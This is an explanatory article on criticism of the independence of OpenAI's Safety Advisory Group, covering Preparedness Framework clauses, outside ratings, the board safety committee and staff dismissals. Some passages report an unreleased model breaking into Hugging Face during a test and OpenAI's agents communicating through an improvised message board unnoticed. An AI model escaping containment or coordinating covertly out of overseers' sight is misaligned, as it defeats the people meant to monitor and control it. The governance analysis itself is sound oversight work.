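# Criticism of the independence of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

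## What the Safety Advisory Group is and what powers it has

The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) is a panel of senior staff at OpenAI. It reviews how dangerous a new model could be and how well the protections around it work, and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the decision. OpenAI created the group in the first version of its Preparedness Framework (OpenAI, 2023), its published policy on severe risks from its models, and released version 2 in April 2025.

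Critics say the Safety Advisory Group is not independent enough for its job. The chief executive picks its members and can overrule them, so critics argue that it cannot hold back a release the company wants for commercial reasons.

OpenAI does not describe the group as independent. In February 2025, OpenAI (2025) called it a "cross-functional body" that makes recommendations to leadership, and OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced version 2, described it as a team of "internal safety leaders". The dispute is over whether an internal advisory panel is enough, which depends largely on the detailed rules it operates under.

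### How a model passes through the Framework

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only risks of "severe harm", which it defines as harm that would kill or seriously injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks three kinds of AI capability that could lead to such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research). Each has a High and a Critical threshold. A model at the High threshold significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm and needs adequate safeguards before deployment. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, meaning it creates a new kind of threat, it needs safeguards during development as well.

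Suppose OpenAI has trained a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws and wants to put it into ChatGPT. The Framework applies because this is a new frontier model that OpenAI plans to release to outside users.

Automated tests come first and measure proxies for the dangerous ability. OpenAI decides in advance which scores would suggest that the model has crossed a threshold. To approximate what a capable attacker could get out of the model, the testers use a version that rarely refuses requests and pair it with the best available supporting software. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound, since people may later find better ways to draw out the ability.

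The results go to the SAG in a Capabilities Report. The SAG can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a "deep dive", which might involve attacks by human experts or a laboratory study by an outside evaluator. It has to weigh all the evidence, including how sound the tests were, and not just the scores. In this example, the SAG rates the imaginary model High for cybersecurity.

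OpenAI must then have a Safeguards Report, which sets out how severe harm could occur, the protections against each route to harm, the evidence that they work, and the residual risk that remains with them in place. It must cover both malicious users and a misaligned model that does the damage on its own. The SAG reads this report alongside the Capabilities Report. The group also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models, so a rival's release can affect how much danger OpenAI's model seems to add. A separate clause lets OpenAI adjust its required safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them. OpenAI must then publicly acknowledge the change, judge that it does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival.

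At this point the SAG has three options. It can recommend deployment if it is confident that the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. It can ask for more evidence that they work. Or it can find them insufficient and recommend stronger safeguards or a different kind of deployment. The options do not include an outright recommendation against releasing the model, though the third comes close, because a High model is not supposed to be deployed without sufficient safeguards.

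Under Section 4.2, the SAG is also to strive for recommendations that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still mitigating the risk of severe harm. This could be sensible, since a narrow fix is better than a long delay if both work equally well. But it also means that safety reviewers have to consider disruption to the launch, which is already the job of plenty of other people at the company.

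The recommendation then goes to OpenAI Leadership, the Framework's term for the chief executive or their designee. Leadership can approve or reject it.

### Who appoints the group, and who can overrule it

Under Appendix B, Leadership appoints the SAG's members for one-year terms and may reappoint them. Leadership also appoints the chair, and OpenAI expects that role to rotate. The chair makes any final decisions the group needs. Since there is no voting rule, the chair can in principle decide alone what the SAG recommends.

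OpenAI does not name the chair or any member in either version of the Framework. Outsiders can learn from the rules what kind of people sit on the panel, but not whether those people also run teams whose work depends on the launch.

Leadership makes all final decisions, "including accepting any residual risks". This is in tension with the requirement that a High model have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk. Section 4.2 makes the SAG responsible for assessing whether safeguards are sufficient, but Appendix B leaves the go/no-go decision with Leadership. If the SAG finds the safeguards insufficient, the most natural reading is that Leadership can disagree, release the model, and still claim to have followed the Framework.

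Leadership can also make decisions without the SAG's participation, and the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'", meaning to block a decision by prolonging debate. This provision seems intended to keep the SAG from stopping a launch by delaying a report. Read literally, it is broader and would cover a decision that the SAG never looked at. It cannot be explained as an emergency measure, because Appendix B has a separate fast-track procedure for emergencies.

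Only the board of directors has authority over Leadership. The board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can review decisions, and the board may reverse them where necessary.

The SAG does decide some things itself. It makes the final decision when it is unclear whether the Framework covers a model. It approves the threat models, which describe how a given ability could lead to severe harm and from which OpenAI derives its thresholds. It can request deep dives, including on models that seem to be nearing the Critical threshold. These powers matter because they affect which models are reviewed and what counts as dangerous. If the SAG were worried, it could also use a deep dive to gain time, but the filibuster clause would let Leadership go ahead before the deep dive was finished.

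### What changed between 2023 and 2025

The filibuster clause and the "non-disruptive" instruction were already in the December 2023 text. The later revision changed other things.

| | December 2023 | April 2025 (version 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment of the SAG | Leadership, in consultation with the board | Leadership |
| Recipients of the SAG's recommendation | Leadership, with the case also shared with the board and the Preparedness team | Leadership |
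| Regular risk reports | Monthly, to the SAG, Leadership and the board | No fixed schedule |
| Condition for release | Risk after safeguards at "medium" or below | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
| Outside checks | Independent audits of the risk evaluations | Third-party tests if OpenAI deems them warranted, and where available |
| Unclear whether a model is covered | No rule | The SAG decides |
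| Final decision | Leadership; the board may reverse it | The same |

The second row is probably the most important for the SAG's independence. Under the 2023 rules, the chair forwarded each case to Leadership and shared it with the board, along with a draft of possible next steps and the reasons for them. The directors would have seen what the SAG thought without relying on the chief executive to pass it on. OpenAI also promised them appropriate documentation without their having to ask. Under version 2, the SSC gets "visibility into processes" and can require reports from Leadership, the people whose decisions it is checking. OpenAI can still send the board the same papers as before, but it no longer promises to. OpenAI presents the governance changes as a clarification in its change log, which doesn't list this one.

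The new condition for release is harder to judge. Under the old one, "medium or below", a release at "high" would have been an obvious breach, so it looks stricter than "sufficiently minimize". But Leadership also made the final decision on changes to the risk ratings in 2023, so the old condition was less strict than it looked. OpenAI had a technical reason for the change too. It used to rerun the capability tests on the model with its safeguards on, but came to regard that method as flawed and now prefers to assess each safeguard separately.

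Some changes in version 2 favored the SAG, which gained the final say on coverage and the power to approve threat models. It therefore has somewhat more authority over the early stages of a review than it had in 2023, but the board has a weaker claim to be told the result.

### Which version is in force

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document with a confusingly similar name, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its obligations under California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It adds little to the SAG's powers. The group may propose updates, and its recommendations inform the written justification for accepting a model's risks, but the document refers readers back to Appendix B for the governance of deployments. OpenAI (2026) said in the announcement that the Preparedness Framework "remains the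 foundation" of its approach.

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI said that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because the text, most of it from December 2023, no longer fitted the systems the company was building. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, traces the decision to two events: OpenAI found that its upcoming model Astra might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and an unreleased model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test.

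Two weeks later, OpenAI was still applying the old text. *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. It used the version 2 definition, which requires exploits in "many hardened real-world critical systems", whereas the 2023 definition required them across all software projects. The words "Preparedness Framework" in the document also link to the April 2025 announcement. OpenAI released the model on 3 September, and its *Safety overview* (2026) again refers to the Critical level "under our Preparedness Framework".

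This is a little odd, since OpenAI said in section 4.4 of version 2 that it expected to update the Framework before any of its models reached Critical. OpenAI had not promised to do so, but the model reached Critical before the Framework was updated.

Version 2 appears to still be in force, though the evidence stops in early November. On 28 September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still "working on a framework" for documenting the safety of training runs, which may or may not be part of the same rewrite. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists no new Preparedness Framework among its posts from 7 October to 9 November. It is unknown whether the rewrite will change the SAG's powers. The two events behind it concern what the models can do and how closely OpenAI monitors them, which gives no particular reason to expect a change in who makes decisions.

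### Four parts of independence

People who argue about whether the SAG is independent often mean different things by "independent". A panel picked by the chief executive could still hold a veto, and a panel of outsiders could be useless if nobody showed it the test results.

OpenAI's Leadership controls who sits on the Safety Advisory Group, and members need its approval every year to stay on. The Framework reserves no seat for anyone from outside OpenAI and sets no grounds for removing a member.

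The SAG has no formal power to block a release. The board does, so the strength of this check depends largely on whether the board would use that power.

The third is information and time. The SAG works from reports that other employees write, and neither version of the Framework guarantees it a minimum number of days to read them. It can seek independent expert opinion on the evidence, which is a real but optional check. Under the 2023 rules, the Preparedness team, which tests models for severe risks, was the main supplier of that evidence. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded this team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes that and says the team remains, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*. Version 2 does not assign the work to the team by name, so a reorganisation would not in itself break the rules, even if it lowered the quality of the reports the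 SAG receives.

The last is whether reviewers and other staff can object without losing their jobs. Any employee can report a suspected violation through OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy, and the company promises to track these reports and investigate them appropriately. Employees can also ask for a summary of the test results and of the SAG's recommendation, within limits for sensitive material. The Framework has no further protection for SAG members who oppose a launch. OpenAI promises to publish its reasons for a deployment decision but does not commit to publishing the SAG's recommendation, so it could explain a deployment without revealing that the SAG had advised against it.

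## Outside analyses of the rules, and the board committee as a reply

Outside researchers who have examined the rules in Appendix B agree that the chief executive can overrule the SAG or decide without it. OpenAI's main reply is that the board can reverse any decision. That reply is stronger than it used to be, because since 2025 the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has had more power than the Framework describes.

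### What the Framework demands

*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) is the closest reading of the Framework's text. It borrows the idea of an "affordance" from psychology and design, where the term means roughly what an object lets a person do. A locked gate refuses entry, for example, while a "keep out" sign only discourages it. The paper sorts the Framework's clauses in the same way. People cannot bypass a clause that demands or refuses an action, but they can ignore one that only requests, encourages or discourages it. The weakest clauses only allow an action.

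They applied this to the chief executive, the SAG and the SSC, and found no demands on any of them. The Framework only requests that the SSC provide oversight. It also requests that the SAG recommend safeguards for High and Critical models and keep its recommendations from being disruptive. It allows the chief executive to reject those recommendations or bypass the risk evaluations entirely. They put only one clause in the strongest category, the filibuster clause, which refuses the SAG any way to block Leadership.

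The criticism that the Framework lacks demands is weaker than the finding about the chief executive, which follows from the plain wording of Appendix B. That criticism rests partly on the argument that the Framework is "materially nothing more than a PDF file", which would be just as true of a policy that gave the SAG a veto.

Coggins and colleagues also wrongly stated that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, co-leads the SSC, and used this to argue that the committee is not independent. They relied on a May 2024 announcement, but Altman had left the committee about a year before their paper came out.

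The text also cannot show how people at OpenAI behave, including whether or how often a chief executive with the right to ignore the SAG uses that right.

### How OpenAI's rules compare with those of other companies

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored twelve companies on 65 criteria they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company scores 0% on a criterion if its framework never mentions the practice and 100% if it meets the highest standard. Vague promises, such as "we may consider", earn lower scores than firm ones.

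| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Median of the twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 32% | 26% | 16% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 28% | 21% | 17% |
| Risk treatment | 38% | 41% | 21% |
| Risk governance | 35% | 49% | 20% |
| Overall | 33% | 34% | 18% |

OpenAI came second overall, one point behind Anthropic. It did better than Anthropic at identifying and analysing risks but fell behind mainly on governance, which covers who makes decisions, who challenges them and who audits the process. The Emirati company G42 also beat OpenAI on governance, with 38%, though SaferAI, which did the scoring, had helped write G42's framework.

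One governance criterion is a dedicated executive in charge of risk. Anthropic scored 75% on it, and G42, Cohere and Microsoft scored 25% for mentioning something similar. Stelling and colleagues did not credit OpenAI with such a role. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

Governance is also where companies could improve most easily. A company that copied the best existing practice on every governance criterion would score 75%, compared with 39% for risk analysis. Deciding who can stop a launch takes no scientific breakthrough, but nobody yet knows how to measure some catastrophic risks well.

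These scores measure what companies have written down, so a careful company that documents little would score badly, and a company could score well without keeping its promises. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which committed to sharing evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that normally contains them. Anthropic's scores are also out of date, because in February 2026 it replaced the policy they were based on.

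The newest rating is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which seven experts graded nine companies. OpenAI scored 2.28 out of 4.3, second to Anthropic's 2.66. It received a C for governance and accountability, while Anthropic received a B. The index's first recommendation to OpenAI was to "remove leadership's ability to override the Safety Advisory Group". The experts viewed OpenAI's testing more favourably, and two of them credited it with covering the broadest range of risks. They used evidence collected up to 3 June 2026, before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach.

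These analyses all rely on the same few clauses to show that the SAG is weak, so they don't count as separate proofs. They are good evidence about OpenAI's rules, but very little evidence about what happens when the SAG objects to a launch.

### When a rival releases first

The clause lets OpenAI relax its safeguards after a rival's release only if the company acknowledges the change, judges that the change adds no meaningful risk, and stays more protective than the rival. OpenAI must also "rigorously confirm" that the rival's system has High or Critical capability, and share information to support its claim to be more protective.

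There is a reasonable case for this. Strict safeguards on OpenAI's model prevent less harm if anyone can already get the same dangerous help from a rival's poorly protected model. They may also push customers towards the less careful company.

The objection is that every developer can reason the same way. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute saw similar conditions across the industry and warned of a race to the bottom. Stelling and colleagues worried that measuring risk relative to competitors could weaken everyone's standards over time.

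The duty to stay more protective limits the damage, since OpenAI can move towards a careless rival's standard but cannot match it. But that rival is whichever company has released the dangerous system, and it may be the least careful in the industry. The conditions also leave OpenAI to judge the overall risk.

The clause is a problem for the SAG mostly because of its timing. Leadership could use it to justify relaxing safeguards the group had asked for, and it would become available just after a competitor's launch, when commercial pressure to respond is probably strongest.

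### Whether the chair should have a veto

Soon after OpenAI published the first Framework in December 2023, critics proposed giving vetoes to both the SAG chair and the head of the Preparedness team. Releasing a dangerous model would then take more than one person's approval. The Future of Life Institute's recommendation would come close to that proposal, because the chair can already make the SAG's final decisions alone. If Leadership could not override the group, the chair would in effect hold a veto.

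The main objection to giving the chair a veto is that the chief executive would then have a reason to appoint someone unlikely to use it. An independent expert who can only persuade might do more good than an agreeable chair who can block a launch but never notices a problem.

This is a strong objection under the current rules, because Leadership picks the chair and can decline to reappoint them after a year. It would be much weaker if the board made the appointment. Even a chair chosen by the chief executive might be more useful with a veto, since the chief executive would have to replace the chair to get past an objection, which others at OpenAI would probably notice. A veto looks worth having, but mainly if someone other than the chief executive chooses who holds it.

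### The board committee

OpenAI already has a body with the power to stop a release, the SSC, which sits one level above the chief executive. At first it did not look very independent, because Altman helped lead a committee whose work included reviewing safety decisions at his own company. When OpenAI (2024) announced the SSC on 28 May 2024, its other leaders were the directors Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman. Its job was to make recommendations to the full board.

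That arrangement lasted less than four months. In September 2024 OpenAI made the SSC an "independent Board oversight committee" under Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University whose research focuses on AI safety. OpenAI also named D'Angelo, Seligman and the retired general Paul Nakasone as members. Morris (2024) reported in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI’s new safety board* that Altman would no longer be a member.

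The committee's powers became firmer in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured. Its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of a new for-profit company that develops and sells the models. California's attorney general agreed not to object to the restructuring in exchange for commitments, which both sides signed. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the SSC belongs to the nonprofit and has an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. It can require changes to a model's safeguards or halt the release, even if the model is within OpenAI's risk thresholds.

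Other terms protect the committee's position:

- Its chair cannot sit on the company's board, but can attend that board's meetings and receives the information it gets.
- On safety and security, directors may consider only OpenAI's mission and must ignore the financial interests of shareholders.
- The nonprofit must notify the attorney general before making any material change to the committee's authority.

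This is far more than the SAG has. KPBS (2025) quoted Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, who expected a "pretty active role" for the committee. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) called the deal a substantial improvement on the original proposal and attributed much of the improvement to the safety powers, although the coalition still considered the deal contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission.

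Some evidence suggests that the committee uses these powers. Kolter testified in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, that there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". At other times, he said, the committee had delayed a model by asking for more data before its final review. He also said nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026) drew on this testimony to mark OpenAI as compliant with the commitment on halting releases.

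Kolter's sworn account is the best public evidence for OpenAI's reply, but he gave the public little to check it against. It is unclear which models the committee delayed, for how long, or whether the SAG had raised the same concerns. A delay that met no resistance also does not show what would happen if the chief executive badly wanted to launch and the committee said no.

In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the SSC. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, and advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In his government job, he will recuse himself from OpenAI matters and from all model evaluations. He is only a non-voting observer on the company's board.

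The appointment gives the committee a second member with the technical background to question a safety report. It also met a deadline in the agreement with California, which gave OpenAI a year to appoint a second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board. Delaware's attorney general set a matching condition, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

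### What the committee needs from management

The SSC has the authority to stop a model, but it relies on the company for most of the information it would need to decide whether to do so. Its members are part-time directors. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, although it had hired people for grantmaking and general operations. At the same trial, Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization" and the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

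The nonprofit does not have to accept this. The company must provide, free of charge, the staff and other resources that the nonprofit reasonably needs, and the nonprofit's board decides if the two disagree. So the committee could probably get its own analysts if the nonprofit's board insisted, though they would still depend on the company for access to models and test results. OpenAI's pilot programme for outside assessors, announced in November 2026, might give the committee another source of information.

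A committee that relies on management's reports can hardly catch something management has missed, as the Hugging Face breach illustrates. OpenAI's agents had been communicating through an improvised message board since May, and staff noticed some of this without understanding its significance. After the attack in July, OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were responsible. It is unknown whether anyone told the SSC about the earlier failures to contain the models. OpenAI has said the committee will oversee its investigation of the breach.

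According to *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics published a year after the agreement, all of the Foundation's 11 directors except Kolter and Christiano also sit on the company's board. Any other member of the SSC therefore has duties to both organisations. The critics also point to D'Angelo's personal stake in Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the agreement.

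The rule that directors must ignore shareholders' interests on safety matters is meant for this situation. It is legally binding, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether a director is following it. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to publish the contract that contains the committee's approval right and disclose when the committee has used its powers. Without the contract, the public does not know which decisions count as "safety and security" decisions.

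Not For Private Gain and the Future of Life Institute share a connection to the advocacy group Encode. Two of the five people who signed the coalition's 2026 review work for Encode, and its founder, Sneha Revanur, was one of the seven experts who graded OpenAI for the institute's index.

### What the law can enforce

Published safety frameworks used to be voluntary promises, but California's SB 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish one and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework. Stelling and colleagues point out that it is still unclear what counts as a violation. In the European Union, companies can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets certain criteria.

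OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework for these two regimes, and Not For Private Gain argues that it is weaker than the Preparedness Framework. The Frontier Governance Framework does not make the SAG responsible for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold or has sufficient safeguards. It says only that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" from outside experts, and it largely leaves out models OpenAI uses internally. If OpenAI can be fined only for violating this document, it could ignore much of the SAG's role without breaking the law.

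A $1 million fine would be trivial for OpenAI, given that the Foundation's stake in the company is worth close to $200 billion. The agreement with California may matter more, because it lets the state take disputes to court and neither side can end it alone. The attorney general's office has also opened an investigation into the Hugging Face breach, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. OpenAI has since asked California's governor to strengthen SB 53, including with independent audits.

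None of this gives the SAG much protection, because SB 53 penalizes a company for breaking its own rules, and OpenAI's rules allow the chief executive to overrule the group.

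## What former employees have said

OpenAI's published rules give little indication of how the company treats staff who worry about safety. Former employees have said much about this since 2024, but most of it concerns OpenAI as a whole, with very little about the SAG.

### Jan Leike's resignation

Jan Leike resigned in May 2024 and explained why in a thread on X. He and Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who left the same week, had led the Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about its priorities for some time, and that his team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power for its research. He also wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", which Security Boulevard quoted in *OpenAI Launches Security Committee Amid Ongoing Criticism*.

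Leike was in a good position to make the complaint about computing power. When OpenAI set up his team in July 2023, it publicly promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. He was also senior enough to see how the company set its priorities. But he did not mention the SAG, which was then only five months old. He came closest when he listed "preparedness" among the areas he thought deserved more of the company's attention. Outsiders cannot tell whether he ever sat on the SAG or read its reports.

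Altman replied that Leike was right, and that OpenAI had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it. A day later Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, posted a longer answer on behalf of them both. They did not address the computing power, but they said that OpenAI might need more time to reach its safety bar for future releases, and that it was fine if this delayed the releases. That promise matters more for the SAG than Leike's charge does, because the SAG's reviews are one place where such a delay would start.

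Leike joined Anthropic, a direct competitor, less than two weeks after his thread. That gave him a commercial interest in OpenAI's reputation, though he had made his criticisms before he announced the move.

Two former directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, made a broader criticism that month in The Economist, arguing that AI companies cannot govern themselves and need government oversight. Both had been on the board that dismissed Altman in November 2023. The board said he had not been open with it, but he returned in less than a week under a different board. Toner and McCauley left before the SAG existed, but their experience weakens OpenAI's argument that the board can always step in, because the one time the board used its full power over the chief executive, its decision did not stand.

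### Exit agreements and the "Right to Warn" letter

Kelsey Piper reported in Vox in May 2024 that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, refused even though the equity made up most of his family's wealth. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the clause and that he was embarrassed by it. Piper then published company documents that contained such terms and carried his signature. OpenAI dropped the terms and released former staff from them.

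This makes it hard to conclude much from the silence of people who left before mid-2024. Some may have had no complaints, and others may have had a lot of money at stake.

Thirteen people signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, in June 2024. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, including Kokotajlo, and the other two had worked at Google DeepMind. The four who still worked at OpenAI all signed anonymously. They asked AI companies to:

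- stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and stop punishing critics financially;
- set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation;
- let current and former staff discuss risks in public, as long as they protect trade secrets;
- not retaliate against people who share confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

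The signatories argued that AI companies know far more about the dangers of their systems than they are required to disclose. Without effective government oversight, employees are among the few people who can hold the companies to account, but confidentiality agreements stop employees from speaking to anyone except the companies. Ordinary whistleblower laws do not help much, because they focus on illegal conduct and many of the risks are not yet regulated.

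The signatories did not mention the SAG, but their last point applies to it. If Altman released a model against the SAG's advice, he would be using a power the Preparedness Framework gives him. An employee alarmed by this might have nothing illegal to report.

OpenAI replied that it agreed on the need for rigorous debate and that it already had an anonymous hotline. Later in 2024 it published its Raising Concerns Policy, which bans retaliation and confirms that staff can go to government agencies. The Future of Life Institute noted in its summer 2025 index that no other company it graded had published its whistleblowing policy in full. These measures meet much of the first two demands but not the fourth, which would have let employees decide for themselves that the official channels had failed.

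William Saunders, one of the signatories, worked at OpenAI for three years, finishing on Leike's team. In September 2024 he told a US Senate subcommittee that the company had pioneered some tests for dangerous capabilities but had repeatedly put deployment ahead of rigour, and that it might miss such capabilities in future models. This criticism is closer to the SAG's work than anything Leike wrote, because a panel that reviews weak tests can reach the wrong answer even if nobody overrules it. However, Saunders had resigned in February 2024, when the SAG was about two months old.

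In 2025 former employees objected to OpenAI's plan to restructure, which would have ended the nonprofit's control of the company. Twelve of them filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit that April, arguing that this control was essential to OpenAI's mission and that OpenAI had cited it when recruiting them. One of the twelve, Steven Adler, had worked on tests of dangerous capabilities. Other former staff signed Not For Private Gain's letters to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. OpenAI answered that the nonprofit would remain, and in May it dropped the plan to end the nonprofit's control. The dispute was about who oversees the chief executive, so it affects the SAG only indirectly. But it is the clearest case of former employees helping to bring about a change, because the final agreement with California gave the board's safety committee its power to halt a release.

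### The October 2026 dismissals

OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, around the start of October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), the Wall Street Journal broke the news on 1 October and reported that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. A week later the three published a letter to the SAG, the Safety and Security Committee and the Mission Advisory Council. They said they wrote to these groups "because you hold oversight responsibility for safety at OpenAI".

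All three had worked closely with the evidence that safety reviews depend on. Korbak studied whether people can monitor a model by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. He was also the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit evaluator of AI models that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face breach. Wang helped lead OpenAI's programme on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough. Balesni worked on tests for misaligned behaviour.

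OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). Chan's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), written for the Associated Press, quotes the company as saying that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI did not specify the information or the policies.

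The researchers gave a separate account of each dismissal in their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*:

- Korbak had been in close contact with METR because the investigation required it, and OpenAI was still writing the relevant policies as it went. He said on X that OpenAI had told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, without giving details.
- Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable. He said he had discussed this work with board members and senior executives, checked in with his managers and removed sensitive details from what he shared.
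- Wang had been given access to an executive's email for recruiting. She had asked the IT department to remove the access, which it failed to do, and she later opened a sensitive email by accident. She said she reported this to the executive within minutes.

They also denied leaking to The Information, which had published an article about model designs that would be harder to monitor. They said the article had damaged their own work.

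The two sides disagree mainly about whether the rules were clear. OpenAI says they were, while the researchers say that "conduct that was considered normal last month" had suddenly become grounds for dismissal. Outsiders cannot settle this without the policies and the messages, which neither side has published. The researchers wrote that they did not "believe" they had gone beyond their jobs and that Korbak "made every effort" to follow the policies, careful wording that allows for an honest mistake. If Wang's account is right, dismissal looks harsh. But that account does not involve an outside safety group, so the three cases may have less in common than the headlines suggested.

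According to Chan, Balesni wrote on X that he believed OpenAI had fired them because they put safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests. The letter contains no accusation that OpenAI fired them for raising concerns. So far, there is little public evidence for Balesni's claim about motive beyond the timing and the kind of work they did.

Korbak and colleagues also praised OpenAI. They wrote that until their dismissal they "could raise safety concerns and disagree openly", and that the company had encouraged them to consult independent safety organisations. This counts against the idea that OpenAI's safety staff have always been afraid to object, since people who have just lost their jobs don't usually praise their employer. But Korbak and colleagues had a reason to describe the old norms as permissive, because their defence depends on that being true.

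They recommended that OpenAI keep its promise to place outside safety auditors inside the company. They also said it should preserve the ability to monitor its most advanced models, and not go ahead with developments that further reduce that ability while safety depends on it. Finally, they recommended that OpenAI publicly reaffirm its open culture and write down how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

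The researchers warned in the letter that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If that is true, it would hurt the SAG even if its own members felt secure, because the group relies on such researchers to write frank reports and to tell it when a test looks wrong. The letter mentions the SAG only as a recipient, and the researchers did not say that the group had failed or that anyone had ignored its advice.

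California's SB 53 would probably not settle the matter either. It protects safety staff who report catastrophic risks to the authorities or to people inside the company with the power to act on them, but it does not give the same protection to someone who takes confidential material to a nonprofit such as METR.

### What the outside assessors can see

The first recommendation referred to Altman's promise on 12 September to give independent evaluators "employee-like access", which followed a similar promise by Anthropic. Ten days later OpenAI published its principles for outside assessors, which included time for the company to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). On 16 November it announced agreements with four organisations: Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their developers; Goodfire, which studies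 what goes on inside models; METR; and Transluce, a nonprofit research lab.

Access differs a lot between them. The table draws on Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and the terms that the AI writer Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| | What it will examine | What it can see | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models (some unreleased), training data and records, monitoring systems, some researchers | Four months; needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof to publish what employees say |
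| Goodfire | Problems that arise during training | The internal workings of models | Mainly advises OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Samples of model versions, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Only that run in the first phase |
| Transluce | How good OpenAI's own alignment tests are | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected tests, transcripts, safety case documents | Six weeks; cannot publish results on internal-only models |

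This is more than outsiders used to get. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published. Under Apollo's new terms, OpenAI can ask for confidential information to be redacted, but it can't ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can also explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Access to training matters too. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo argued that tests on a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

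The assessors still see much less than an employee can. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. If an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Von Arx also pointed out that none of the assessors can read staff conversations on OpenAI's internal Slack. These limits matter for judging the SAG because conversations would reveal much more than training records about whether reviewers felt pressure to approve a launch.

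OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list and can ask the company to confirm what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

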